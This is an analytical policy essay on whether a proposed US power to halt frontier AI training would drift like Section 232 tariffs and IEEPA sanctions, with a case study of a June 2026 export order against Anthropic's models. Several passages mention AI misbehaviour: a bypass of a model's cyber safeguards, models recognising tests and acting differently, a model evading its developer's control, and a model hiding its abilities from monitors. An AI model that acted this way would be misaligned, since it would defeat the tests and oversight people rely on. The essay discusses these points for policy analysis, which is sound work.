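Before 2017, officials found a threat in nine of 26 cases, and presidents acted on six of those nine. Hammond, Jones and Murrill (2020) tentatively date the last of these actions to 1986. Since 2017, officials have found a threat in 16 of the 17 investigations they completed. Governments opened about one investigation every two years up to 2017, and have opened about one every six or seven weeks since January 2025.

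The key wording of the law stayed the same throughout. Section 232 does not define national security, but it requires officials to recognise "the close relation of the economic welfare of the Nation to our national security" and to consider foreign competition and unemployment. A Commerce Department guide, quoted by BMO Economics, extends the term to the "general security and welfare of certain industries". A tariff to protect steelworkers' jobs therefore arguably serves a purpose that Congress wrote into the law. The problem is more that Congress made the purpose so broad than that presidents departed from it.

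The case of imported cars looks more like drift. Hammond and colleagues say that Trump suggested tariffs on cars "to create negotiating leverage". The law lets a president negotiate about the imports that cause a threat, but the prospect of car tariffs can also win concessions on unrelated matters. Trump imposed no car tariffs in his first term but introduced them in 2025, relying on an investigation that the department had finished in 2019.

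Section 232 was little used for thirty years, and in 2016 an observer could reasonably have called it a relic. Then voters elected a president who liked tariffs, and the law was already there for him to use. That may be the most uncomfortable part of this history for anyone designing a stop power, because legislators who write a standing power can't choose who will hold it decades later.

### How a stop power compares

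Seven features helped presidents stretch these two laws, though not all were equally strong in both. They are a vague trigger, a single official who finds the facts, a free choice of target, a benefit to whoever uses the power, continuation by default, weak review and frequent use.

The trigger for a stop power looks harder to misuse. The FRONTIER Act requires an imminent catastrophic risk, and a Secretary could hardly claim that a trade deficit or the loss of factory jobs is one. But narrow wording only helps if someone can tell whether the risk exists, which is harder for a half-trained model than for a shipment of steel.

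The FRONTIER Act's arrangements for finding facts look worse. Under Section 232, a Secretary at least investigates before the president decides. This division has achieved little lately, perhaps because a president can dismiss a Secretary who reports no threat. The FRONTIER Act would give both jobs to the Secretary of Commerce, whose department found a threat in all nine of its latest Section 232 investigations. An independent fact-finder would improve on both older laws, but the Supreme Court's June 2026 ruling on removal protections makes one hard to create.

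The FRONTIER Act's computing threshold would leave a Secretary only a few companies to choose from, whereas Trump read IEEPA as letting him pick any country, product and rate. But a stop order names one developer, while a tariff normally applies to everyone who imports the product. Broad measures can also become selective. After imposing the steel and aluminium tariffs in 2018, Trump exempted certain products and countries, negotiated quotas with some governments and raised the rates for others. A Secretary could do much the same with orders that apply only to particular persons or purposes.

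Unlike a tariff, a stop order raises no revenue. This removes a real temptation, since a government that has collected $175 billion from tariffs will not readily give up the means of collecting more. A halt would reduce tax revenue, and it could weaken an industry that most administrations want to see ahead of China's. But revenue can't be the main cause of drift. Presidents stretched IEEPA for decades through sanctions, which don't raise money the way tariffs do, and the threatened car tariffs raised nothing in Trump's first term. In these cases the president gained bargaining power because somebody wanted him to lift a restriction or not to impose one. A stop order would give him, or his Secretary, considerable bargaining power of the same kind.

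Because a stop order raises no revenue, a developer could not use the argument that won *Learning Resources* for the importers, which was that a tariff is a tax. The Court's point about express authority would help the government, since the FRONTIER Act expressly lets the Secretary suspend development. Ropes & Gray's *Supreme Court Strikes Down IEEPA Tariffs* (2026) reports that most observers think Section 232 tariffs are harder to challenge, partly because the statute expressly lets the president adjust imports, and the same might be true of stop orders. A developer would probably have to challenge the finding of danger itself, which is where judges are least willing to intervene.

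One of the FRONTIER Act's strengths is that it keeps orders from continuing by default. Final orders expire after 90 days unless a new written finding extends them, which is stricter than the yearly notice required under IEEPA. It is far stricter than Section 232, which let a president act in 2025 on a finding from 2019. The 2018 Section 232 tariffs on steel and aluminium also remain in force and now cover products made from those metals, as the Congressional Research Service's *Section 232 Tariffs on Steel and Aluminum* (2026) explains. A developer with plans on hold and impatient investors would also contest a renewal much harder than anyone contests the renewal of an emergency declared in 1979.

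Still, IEEPA emergencies also expire unless the president renews them, and the deadline no longer limits him because he can renew them alone. Section 122 is a better model. It limits tariffs to 150 days unless Congress votes to extend them, according to Mondaq's *The US Supreme Court Rejects IEEPA Tariffs*.

Officials can sometimes evade an expiry date by using a different law. Presidents declared six emergencies on the Brennan Center list, each titled "Continuation of Export Control Regulations", to keep the rules of the main export-control statute in force after it had lapsed. The latest dates from August 2001 and was still in force in June 2026. A time limit in the FRONTIER Act would be similarly weak if a Secretary could let an order expire and then restrict the same developer under export-control law.

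How well review would work is largely unknown, because neither older law offers a hearing like the one in the FRONTIER Act. In practice, courts have required little of presidents. *Section 232 Explained*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says judges are reluctant to second-guess a president who determines that something threatens national security. Under IEEPA, the government may also show classified evidence to a judge without showing it to the other side. Congress has had trouble even getting documents. In December 2019 it gave the Trump administration 30 days to publish the report on car imports, but the report did not come out until 2021, under the Biden administration.

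How quickly courts rule matters as much as the standard of review. The challenge to the IEEPA tariffs succeeded about a year after Trump announced the first of them. In that time, a Secretary could issue a provisional order, then three full-length final orders in a row, and be more than halfway through a fourth. Even if the developer won, the model might no longer be worth training by then.

### Targets with lawyers

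Sanctions fall mostly on foreigners, who cannot vote. Many have no constitutional rights to assert in an American court, and they may need the government's permission to pay a lawyer out of frozen funds. A frontier developer has constitutional rights, plenty of money and allies in Congress. This is a good reason to think the danger is smaller than the history of sanctions suggests, and *Learning Resources* supports it. American companies, including a maker of educational toys and a wine importer, brought that case and defeated a president on one of his central policies.

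The same case also shows why a developer might do less well. So many importers paid the tariffs that it did not matter if most of them preferred not to sue. Most of the big retailers, which had paid far more than the toy company, stayed out until late in the case. A stop order would have one main target. If that company chose not to sue, hardly anyone else would have both the standing and the motive to sue, and its rivals might welcome the delay.

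A company might well choose not to sue, because it would probably want government contracts, export licences and help with electricity supply, and because a Secretary might offer to lift the order quickly in return for a concession. Money and lawyers would protect a developer best against an order that threatened to ruin it, and much less against a demand that was easier to meet than to fight. A settlement would also leave no court judgment to guide other developers or restrain later Secretaries.

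It is also unclear how long sanctions will continue to fall mostly on foreigners. The 2001 order on the Western Balkans was extended to American citizens by deleting one word, and several later orders did the same. Presidents mostly left Americans alone because they had little reason to target them, and the statute would not always have prevented it.

### Whether a halt is too rarely useful to drift

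A defender of the stop power could accept most of this and still reject the comparison, arguing that tariffs came to be used for other purposes because they are useful every day. Some industry always wants protection, some foreign government always wants relief, and millions of buyers share the cost and barely notice it. The defender could add that officials would seldom be tempted to halt AI training, because a halt is rarely useful and it wastes expensive work, alarms investors and helps foreign competitors.

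A power that is used often is easier to turn to other purposes, because the officials who use it acquire staff, standard forms and precedents. Since 1990 presidents have issued roughly 4.5 executive orders a year under IEEPA, according to Casey and colleagues, and each one makes the next look more normal. A Secretary who had issued one stop order in ten years would have no such routine, and journalists and members of Congress would examine any use he made of the power.

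But usefulness does not explain the history of Section 232 well. Tariffs would have been just as useful to steelmakers in the 1990s as in 2018, yet when Congress asked for an investigation of iron ore and steel imports in 2001, the Commerce Department found no threat. Officials evidently felt bound by the law's purpose for a long time, and later they did not. A tempting power can stay within its limits for decades if the people who hold it respect those limits, but its use can change very quickly once they stop.

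The history of sanctions raises a different doubt, which is that narrower measures may be used more often. Carter's orders against Iran eventually covered virtually all economic contact between the two countries, and a president has few occasions for such drastic measures. From the 1990s onwards, presidents increasingly targeted particular groups and individuals instead. Some writers attribute the change to concern for the populations that broad sanctions had hurt. Targeted sanctions were less cruel, but they were also easier to impose, and the number of emergencies in force kept growing.

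A stop power could develop in the same way. Few officials would want to halt all of a leading company's training, but many more might find a use for an order that delayed one fine-tuning run, excluded one group of customers or required one extra safeguard. Lieu and Rasser favour graded remedies because these limit the harm that each order does, and they are probably right about that. But when an order does less harm, officials can justify issuing it more often and for less serious reasons.

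Threats weaken the objection further. Trump got some use out of threatening car tariffs for years before he imposed any. A Secretary could likewise mention section 8 in a meeting with a chief executive and get what he wanted without ever issuing a stop order. The objection is therefore a good answer to the fear of repeated, complete halts, for which tariffs are a poor guide, but a much weaker answer to the fear of partial orders and private threats. A legislature could make partial orders as hard to issue as full ones, but a Secretary facing a minor flaw would then have less reason to choose the milder remedy.

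## The June 2026 order against Anthropic

The closest real case to an order to stop training is a letter that Howard Lutnick, the US Commerce Secretary, sent to Anthropic on 12 June 2026. The letter restricted access to two finished models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, but did not stop Anthropic from training models. It is still the best available evidence on whether officials can act against a frontier developer without a new statute, and on their mix of reasons for doing so.

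### Eighteen days in June

On 2 June, Trump signed an executive order that invited developers to give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before releasing it. Taking part was voluntary, and the law firm HSF Kramer (2026) notes that the order expressly ruled out mandatory licensing.

A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5, for general use, had strong safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive work. According to The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a person close to the company said the government had tested Fable 5 before the launch and approved it.

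Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way round Fable 5's safeguards, and the government heard about it. On Friday 12 June, officials asked Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source close to the company told Fox Business that the officials gave no details and wanted the model offline within 90 minutes. Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 that afternoon. From then on, Anthropic needed a licence to give any foreign person access to either model, including foreigners living in the United States and its own foreign employees. The requirement would last "until further notice", and Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models*.

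Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. The Cato Institute pointed out that the public learned of the order from the company, not the government.

The two sides then met almost daily. On 26 June, Lutnick sent a second letter that allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and to its own foreign employees. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, puts the list at more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), and Fable 5 stayed offline.

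Meanwhile, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests to the main model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that in over 99 per cent of cases the classifier blocks the technique Amazon found, though it also refuses harmless requests more often. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were extremely strong. Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

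### Why lawyers doubted the legal basis

Lutnick used an is-informed letter, a Commerce Department notice telling one company that it now needs a licence for a given export. The department has used these letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese buyers. The letters are confidential and take effect immediately. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that, unlike licence decisions, they do not need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy Departments (S&P Global, 2026).

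The letter cited two provisions. The first, 15 C.F.R. 744.22, lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. The second, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used it before.

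The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) finds some factual basis for the concern about foreign intelligence services, given these models' reported hacking abilities. But the first provision concerns particular countries, and the letter applied equally to a Canadian accountant and a Chinese intelligence officer. Mayer Brown calls a worldwide requirement on those grounds unprecedented.

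A more basic doubt is whether using a model involves an export at all. A user of Fable 5 receives answers, while the model's weights stay on the company's servers. Under the export rules, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export to that person's home country, but only if the company "releases" the technology. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the department said in 2016 that potential access alone is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules. Its advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 treated remote access to software similarly, and Mayer Brown notes that they are still on the department's website. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought the department lacked that authority.

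The government could reply that access may eventually give away much of the technology, because foreign laboratories can send a model huge numbers of questions and train their own models on the answers, a practice called distillation. However, the Harvard Law Review essay points out that engineers can also, with enough work, reconstruct a program's source code from the version a computer runs, and the rules still do not treat sharing that version with a foreigner in the United States as an export. The government could also reply, as Rozenshtein explains, that an individual answer could be controlled technology if it helped someone build a cyber weapon. This could justify a control on dangerous answers, but the letter covered the models as a whole, including their answers on harmless subjects such as cooking.

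The government's case was much stronger for the weights, which most of these lawyers accept are technology. The people who train a model work directly with its weights, so a licence requirement on the weights of an unfinished model could remove every foreign researcher from the project. At a company that employs many foreign researchers, that might slow or halt training without an order to stop.

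### A lawsuit without a ruling

Anthropic negotiated instead of suing. It had recently filed for a stock market listing, and Bove suggests that open hostility with the administration could have obstructed the listing. Legion LegalTech, an American customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada, did sue, filing a complaint in the federal court in Washington on 23 June. It said it had built its platform on Fable 5 and had a contractual right to use the model, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). The company asked the court to cancel the order, arguing that it went beyond the export-control statute and that the model was "informational material", which IEEPA protects from government restrictions.

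Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), from the firm that represented Legion, quotes one of the firm's lawyers saying that every company building on American AI still faces "the same threat of arbitrary disruption". She was speaking for Legion's side, but no court decided whether the order was lawful, and a future Secretary could try to issue another order on the same legal basis.

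HSF Kramer advises companies in Anthropic's position that cooperation may get them a better and faster result than litigation. That is probably good advice for a single company, but if every company follows it, the courts may never decide how far this power extends.

The case also shows that someone other than the developer can have a reason to challenge an order. Legion could claim a loss because it was paying for a finished product. A model still in training has no customers, so a developer that preferred to settle a training dispute quietly would probably not face a lawsuit like Legion's.

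### The case for a genuine security motive

The government's account is coherent. Officials had evidence, from a company they trusted, that people could bypass the safeguards on a model with powerful hacking abilities. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the flaw amounted to the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. A senior White House official told Politico that export controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us", according to IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. On the day of the order, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported another official as saying that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, perhaps within a few weeks.

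Officials' next steps largely fit this account. They first restored the more powerful model to American organisations that defend critical infrastructure, which makes sense if they were worried about foreign attackers. They lifted the remaining restrictions after Anthropic improved its safeguards and a federal body tested them. The episode lasted 18 days, while tariffs that presidents imposed as bargaining chips have often lasted for years.

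The settlement also counts against the idea that officials used the order to win the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over military uses of its models. That dispute began in February. The commitments Anthropic published on 30 June cover early access for government testers, faster reports of flaws, joint research and an industry standard, but include no concession on surveillance or autonomous weapons. Officials who wanted to force such a concession would have had good reason to keep the order in place for longer.

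OpenAI was also under pressure. In late June, it limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. This weakens the claim that officials cared only about Anthropic's models, although OpenAI received a request rather than an order.

### The case for a secondary motive

R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* describes the order as selective treatment of a "disfavored firm". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated it as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel the company. His reaction makes it reasonable to suspect that the order singled out Anthropic because the company was out of favor, though it does not show why Lutnick acted. The letter contained no technical findings that might have dispelled that suspicion.

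The two sides also disagree about how serious the flaw was. Anthropic says that several less capable models, including some from its competitors, found the same software vulnerabilities that Amazon reported Fable 5 finding. If so, the order removed little danger, and it is hard to explain why officials reportedly had no plans to restrict those other models. But administration officials told Fox Business (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*) that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that opened up the full abilities of the more advanced model. Anthropic had an interest in calling the flaw minor, but the government has not published the evidence that would settle the matter.

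The form of the order also looks suspicious, because it barred only foreigners from a model that an American criminal could misuse just as easily. This would normally be evidence of a secondary use, but here it has an innocent explanation, since export law gives officials no authority over American users. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that officials wanted the model withdrawn for everybody and knew a ban on foreigners would achieve this.

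If Transformer is right, the real reason for the order was safety, and the stated ground was partly a pretext. Congress wrote the export-control law to keep sensitive technology away from foreign adversaries, and officials would have used it to recall a consumer product at home. That would be mission drift, and it could have happened even if officials had no grudge against Anthropic. The same order might have been proper under a stop power designed for dangerous models.

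Some officials also suggested that they were punishing the company for its attitude. One told Fox Business that Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding had led to the controls and damaged trust. The administration's side claimed that Amodei was unreachable at a wellness retreat, while a source close to the company said there was no retreat and executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes. Several sources said the government had told Anthropic that Fable 5 would be the first test case for the new executive order on AI.

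Kessler went further in July, when a congressman asked him how the government could make the next developer cooperate with a voluntary review. He replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the executive order's process. So the June order, whatever prompted it, had become a way to make a voluntary scheme work more like a compulsory one. This is still related to preventing harm from AI, but Trump's executive order had disclaimed mandatory licensing, and Congress had never voted for mandatory licensing.

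On the available evidence, a real security scare probably caused the order. The administration wanted American AI companies to succeed, so it had little reason to take a leading product offline only to retaliate against Anthropic, and it restored the product quickly. But its bad relationship with the company probably made officials move from a request to an order sooner than they would have with a company they trusted. If a friendlier company could have fixed the same flaw without having its product taken offline, the order was at least partly a secondary use. Only the officials' internal messages could show whether a friendlier company would have been treated differently.

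### Whether the FRONTIER Act would have prevented the order

The FRONTIER Act would give its stop power to the same official who sent the June letter. The exclusivity rule in section 8(l) of the U.S. House bill would bar all federal officials, including him and the president, from restricting a frontier model by any other route when they act "in whole or in substantial part" because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Another law could authorise such a restriction only if it expressly referred to section 8. A restriction that broke this rule would be unenforceable, and the developer could ask a court to block it.

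If the rule had applied in June, Lutnick would probably have issued a provisional order instead, and the procedure would have been noticeably better.

| | The June letter | A provisional order under the FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Stated basis | Diversion to foreign military intelligence, and control of an emerging technology | A preliminary determination of imminent catastrophic risk |
| Users affected | Foreign persons, and in practice everyone | Everyone, or any group that the Secretary names |
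| Chance to fix the problem first | None required | Required, unless the Secretary explains in writing why the danger cannot wait |
| Way out | Apply for a licence | Meet stated criteria, including any corrective action that would remove the risk |
| Time limit | None | 45 days |

The Act would also have required the Secretary to send Congress a copy of the order within three days. But a provisional order could still have kept Fable 5 offline for more than twice as long as the June letter did, and a court could not normally have reviewed it in that time.

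Its definition of danger would have helped Anthropic more. A risk is catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of property damage. If the risk is that a model will help someone create a cyber weapon, the model must also provide help that "is not publicly available". Anthropic's claim that other public models could do the same thing would therefore have been central to the case, whereas export-control law did not require Lutnick to answer it.

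But the rule might not have applied. Lutnick's letter referred to foreign military intelligence and emerging technology and did not allege an imminent catastrophe. The government could argue that the order rested only on those grounds, so section 8(l) did not apply to it. Anthropic could reply that the real ground was the fear of a major cyberattack, and quote Sacks on the cyber weapon. The bill does not specify whether a court should consider the official's stated ground or the real one. If only the stated ground matters, a careful official can avoid the rule by choosing different words. Otherwise, the developer has to prove what the official was thinking, which is especially hard for an outsider.

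The phrase "in substantial part" offers some protection, because an official could not avoid the rule by adding a foreign-policy reason to an order that was mainly about catastrophe. He would have to leave catastrophe out, and other officials would have to avoid talking about cyber weapons on television. That is hard during a crisis. It would be easier in a slower dispute, where officials have time to prepare their reasons and a secondary motive is also more likely.

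Only the developer can sue under section 8(l), so a customer like Legion would need some other legal basis for a claim. Because Anthropic did not want to contest the June order, the rule might have gone unenforced even if it had clearly applied.

Congress could close the gap by applying the rule to every federal restriction on a frontier model, whatever the reason for the restriction. But that would also stop the government from using ordinary export controls to keep a model's weights away from a foreign army, and few legislators would accept that. A narrower version could require officials to use section 8 whenever an export order names a particular frontier model and covers foreigners of every nationality. This would have applied to the June letter without affecting controls aimed at particular countries.

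### What a statute would replace

The June order confirms part of Lieu and Rasser's case for a narrow law, since officials took two models off the market without a new statute. But the FRONTIER Act would replace that improvised power only when officials said they were acting against an imminent catastrophe. An official with a secondary motive could choose whichever law required the least explanation.

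The argument is weaker still for training, because existing laws apply to it less easily. LawAI's memorandum *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* surveys the laws that might be used and puts the Defense Production Act first. This Korean War law lets a president tell companies to put certain contracts ahead of others and, on its face, lets him allocate materials and facilities for national defence. In theory, the government could direct scarce chips away from a developer, or order it to work on something other than a dangerous model. LawAI considers this unlikely and says it would be a more aggressive use of the law than any before. No president has used the allocation power since the end of the Cold War, and when LawAI wrote, the law's authorisation was due to expire in September 2025.

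IEEPA is also poorly suited to stopping a training run, since a run inside the United States may involve neither a foreign threat nor a foreign transaction. Export controls on weights could keep foreign staff away from a model, but they would not stop American staff from continuing to train it.

Refusing to pass a statute would do little to stop officials from taking a finished model off the market, as Lutnick has already shown they can, but it would leave them with no clear way to halt a training run. A legal power to stop training would therefore be mostly new authority. Without it, officials could still affect training indirectly, because a developer that expects to lose access to its customers has less reason, and eventually less money, to train the next model.

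## Triggers that outsiders cannot check

The main legal obstacle to using the FRONTIER Act's stop power for other purposes is its requirement of an imminent catastrophic risk. But this requirement works well only if someone outside the government can tell whether the Secretary of Commerce's finding of such a risk is true, and very few people can judge the dangers of a frontier model.

### Why pretexts and mistakes look alike

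Testers check whether a model is dangerous by setting it tasks that resemble steps towards a disaster. They might ask it to correct a faulty laboratory procedure for growing a virus, or let it operate a computer and see whether it can break into a practice network. They then compare its results with those of human experts.

Test results need a lot of interpretation. A low score may mean that the model lacks the ability, or that the testers gave it poor instructions or the wrong software. A model that saw similar questions during training may score higher than its ability warrants. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) found that leading models could distinguish tests from ordinary use well above chance, though less reliably than people could.

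A model in training is even harder to judge. Testers can examine a saved copy of the weights, but officials mostly want to know what the model will be able to do after several more weeks of training and some fine-tuning, so they have to forecast from an uncertain measurement.

Suppose a Secretary halts a run because a test suggests that the finished model could help someone design a toxin. To repeat the test, outsiders would need the unfinished model and the test questions, which testers keep secret so that nobody can train a model on the answers. If the test later proves faulty, the Secretary will say that he relied on the best evidence he had, which would not show whether he acted honestly or wanted to delay a particular company.

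The dishonest official could use a real test result instead of inventing one. If a safe model had a 5 per cent chance of failing each of 20 independent tests, it would fail at least one about 64 per cent of the time. He could cite that failure and leave out the other 19 results.

Some government testing will be closed to outsiders from the start. In a June executive order, Trump told agencies to develop a classified benchmarking process for frontier models, according to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026).

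Officials can stretch a technical trigger even in a field that outsiders understand well. The Federal Power Act lets the US Energy Department order power plants to run during an emergency. *One Year of Trump's Energy Emergency in Context and in Court* (2026), a Harvard Law School paper, concludes that orders overriding the planned retirement of coal and gas plants differ significantly from historical practice and have a shaky legal basis. In May 2025, the department ordered a Michigan coal plant to stay open for 90 days, then renewed the order in August and November. Final orders under the FRONTIER Act could follow the same pattern. Critics can dispute the electricity orders using the supply and demand forecasts that grid operators publish, but critics of an order to stop AI training would have no comparable independent figures.

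### The case for a measurable trigger

Supporters of a statute can reply that even an imperfect technical trigger restrains officials more than the "unusual and extraordinary threat" that IEEPA requires. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article published by LawAI, cites the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer's example of a speed limit of 55 miles per hour. The limit is a crude way to promote safe driving, since some people drive safely at 60 and others dangerously at 50, but it is much easier to follow and enforce consistently than an instruction to "drive safely". A trigger that specifies deaths and dollars is closer to the speed limit than IEEPA's trigger, which resembles the instruction.

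A specific trigger also makes some lies harder to tell. When Trump declared an emergency partly over the prosecution of Jair Bolsonaro, he did not have to make a factual claim that an engineer could refute. An order under the FRONTIER Act would have to describe "with reasonable particularity" how the work on a model creates the danger. If the Secretary made the danger up, his staff would have to knowingly write a false technical claim, and the developer's engineers would immediately recognise that it was false.

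This argument is convincing about invented dangers but weaker about exaggerated ones. A Secretary could not plausibly say that a model which fails every biology test is about to help someone start an epidemic. He could much more easily describe a real but ambiguous result as alarming. Frontier models are capable enough that most will probably produce a few such results.

### What the Secretary would have to find

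The wording of the trigger may still change. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a revised FRONTIER Act from Lori Trahan, the Massachusetts Democrat who wrote the original with Obernolte. Two newer proposals, the SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act, would also let the government block dangerous models. Lau and colleagues add that Trahan's revision would require audits when AI systems help build new models, which could give officials better evidence about models in development.

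The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives bill requires a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to a single incident above the Act's thresholds of 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also happen in one of these ways:

- The model provides help, not publicly available, with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon.
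- The model carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

These conditions would exclude thousands of small frauds, because the harm must come from a single incident. They would also exclude a stock market crash, because the bill does not count losses in the value of shares.

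However, the bill does not say how likely the disaster has to be. A Secretary could call a one-in-ten chance of 60 deaths "material", but he could say the same of a one-in-10,000 chance of a million deaths, since that averages 100 deaths. A single theft can also exceed $1 billion. In February 2025, hackers stole about $1.5 billion of cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit. The bill counts intangible property, so a model that could provide new and important help with a similar theft might meet the definition.

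The bill defines "imminent" loosely. An imminent catastrophic risk is one that is "present or impending", so the harm itself can be years away. On a literal reading, a model would qualify today if there were a material chance that somebody would misuse it in five years. A judge might reject this reading, because people normally use "imminent" for things that are about to happen, but courts usually follow a statute's own definitions.

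Anthropic has drafted a competing bill with a slightly tighter trigger. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a law firm's summary, says the draft uses the same casualty and damage figures but requires a "near-term" risk. The Commerce Department would also have to ask a federal judge to halt the model, so the official who alleged the danger could not act alone. As the firm describes it, though, the draft covers the release and use of models and does not mention training.

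If the FRONTIER Act's trigger were read so broadly that every leading model presented a "present" and "material" risk, it would not help the Secretary decide which one to stop, and he could choose for other reasons. A similar problem arose with the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an American law against hacking that makes it a crime to use a computer without authorisation. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* explains that this law, taken literally, would make criminals of the hundreds of millions of Americans who share passwords or look at social media at work. A federal appeals court rejected the literal reading because "ubiquitous, seldom-prosecuted crimes invite arbitrary and discriminatory enforcement".

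Congress could reduce this freedom by specifying a probability and a period, such as a 1 per cent chance of disaster within a year. Nobody can estimate that probability accurately, so officials could still adjust the estimate to get the answer they wanted. But they would have to commit to a number, and outsiders could compare it with the numbers they gave for other companies' models.

#### Technical assessments and advice

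If the Secretary has published methods "bearing on the finding", the bill would require him to apply them to the developer's work before he makes a final finding, and to attach the results. But it would not require him to publish any methods, and if he had published none, he could issue a final order without testing the model. A provisional order would never require a technical assessment.

Publishing methods would not fully solve the problem, because officials can design a method to produce the result they want. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Power Act* describes an April 2025 executive order that required the Energy Department to write a protocol for identifying critical power plants. The protocol had to include every available legal means of ensuring that those plants were "appropriately retained", so the president had decided what would happen to the plants before the department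 had worked out how to identify them. A Secretary who already wanted to stop a particular AI model could choose tests it was likely to fail.

Congress could require the Secretary to consult outside experts and then publish his methods by a fixed date. It would probably have to allow an exception for new dangers that no existing test covers, and a Secretary with a pretext would be tempted to use it. But he would still have to explain why none of his own tests applied.

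The Secretary's adviser would not be much of a check either. The Secretary appoints the Under Secretary for AI Security, and the bill does not require him to follow or record the Under Secretary's advice. At a hearing, he would have to show the developer all the information he relied on, but that might not include an opinion he ignored. A simple improvement would be to attach the Under Secretary's written opinion to every order. The Secretary could still overrule it, but Congress and the developer would know if he did.

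#### Coverage thresholds

The rules on which models the power covers are much harder to manipulate. Officials could raise the threshold of 10^26 operations but not lower it. The Under Secretary would have to review it every two years, and any increase would go through public comment and take effect at least 180 days after publication.

The power could still come to cover more companies, because better chips will let more developers afford 10^26 operations, and all of them will fall under the Act unless the Under Secretary raises the threshold. When a developer modifies an earlier model, the bill also counts the computing used in the "original training run", so a small company that slightly adapts another company's very large model might qualify as a frontier developer. An Under Secretary could also raise the threshold just enough to exempt a favoured company, but he would have to do it in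 public and wait six months, so the favour would be hard to hide.

### Computing power, tests and incidents

The FRONTIER Act uses computing power to decide which models it covers and a forecast of harm to decide when the Secretary may act. A legislature could instead rely on computing power alone, or allow action only after an incident. Each choice makes some kinds of misuse easier and others harder.

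| Basis for an order | How outsiders could check it | How officials could stretch it | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Estimate it from chips, running time and electricity use | Change which computing counts | Dangerous models that need less computing |
| Capability tests | Repeat the tests, if they have access to the model | Select alarming tests or results | Abilities that the testers failed to bring out |
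| Incidents | Examine the damage and the computer logs | Blame the model for a person's actions, or exaggerate a minor fault | The first disaster |

The pause in Senator Bernie Sanders's bill to ban superintelligence depends almost entirely on how much computing a system's training used. According to Landes, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, it would cover systems trained with more than 10^25 operations. An official could not easily misstate the amount used. He would have to exaggerate it tenfold to bring a run of 10^24 operations under the rule, and the developer could refute him with its electricity bills.

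Computing power measures the size of a training run, but how dangerous a model is depends on much else. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* describes how such proxies fail. In 1992, Congress wrote detailed rules for home music copying on the assumption that most households would soon own digital audio tape recorders. The rules excluded recordings on computer hard drives. When a company began selling an early MP3 player that copied music from computers, an appeals court held that the law did not cover it, though it acknowledged that this reading would "effectively eviscerate the Act". A computing threshold could similarly become obsolete if developers learn to build dangerous models with far fewer operations.

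Broad wording can cause the opposite error. In 1998, Congress banned technology designed to get round copyright protection, mainly with illegal decoding boxes in mind. Pirates used software instead, and courts applied the ban to computer code and to links to websites that offered it. The law soon raised questions about free speech that legislators had not expected.

The article recommends that governments review their rules often and update them quickly. This is sensible advice for keeping rules effective, but it partly conflicts with preventing drift, because an official who can update a rule can also widen it. The FRONTIER Act's one-way threshold helps prevent drift, but it would leave a dangerous model trained with just under 10^26 operations out of the Secretary's reach until Congress acted. That drawback seems acceptable for a power to halt a single company's work, although people who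 expect rapid progress in training methods may disagree.

Incidents are easier to check than forecasts when they cause visible harm. The AI Kill Switch Act's covered incidents include unintended conduct by a model that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage. Officials could not easily invent 10 deaths, though they might blame the model for something its user did. However, the Act also covers a model hiding its abilities from a monitoring system. Deciding whether that has happened requires interpreting the model's behaviour, which is about as difficult as interpreting a capability test.

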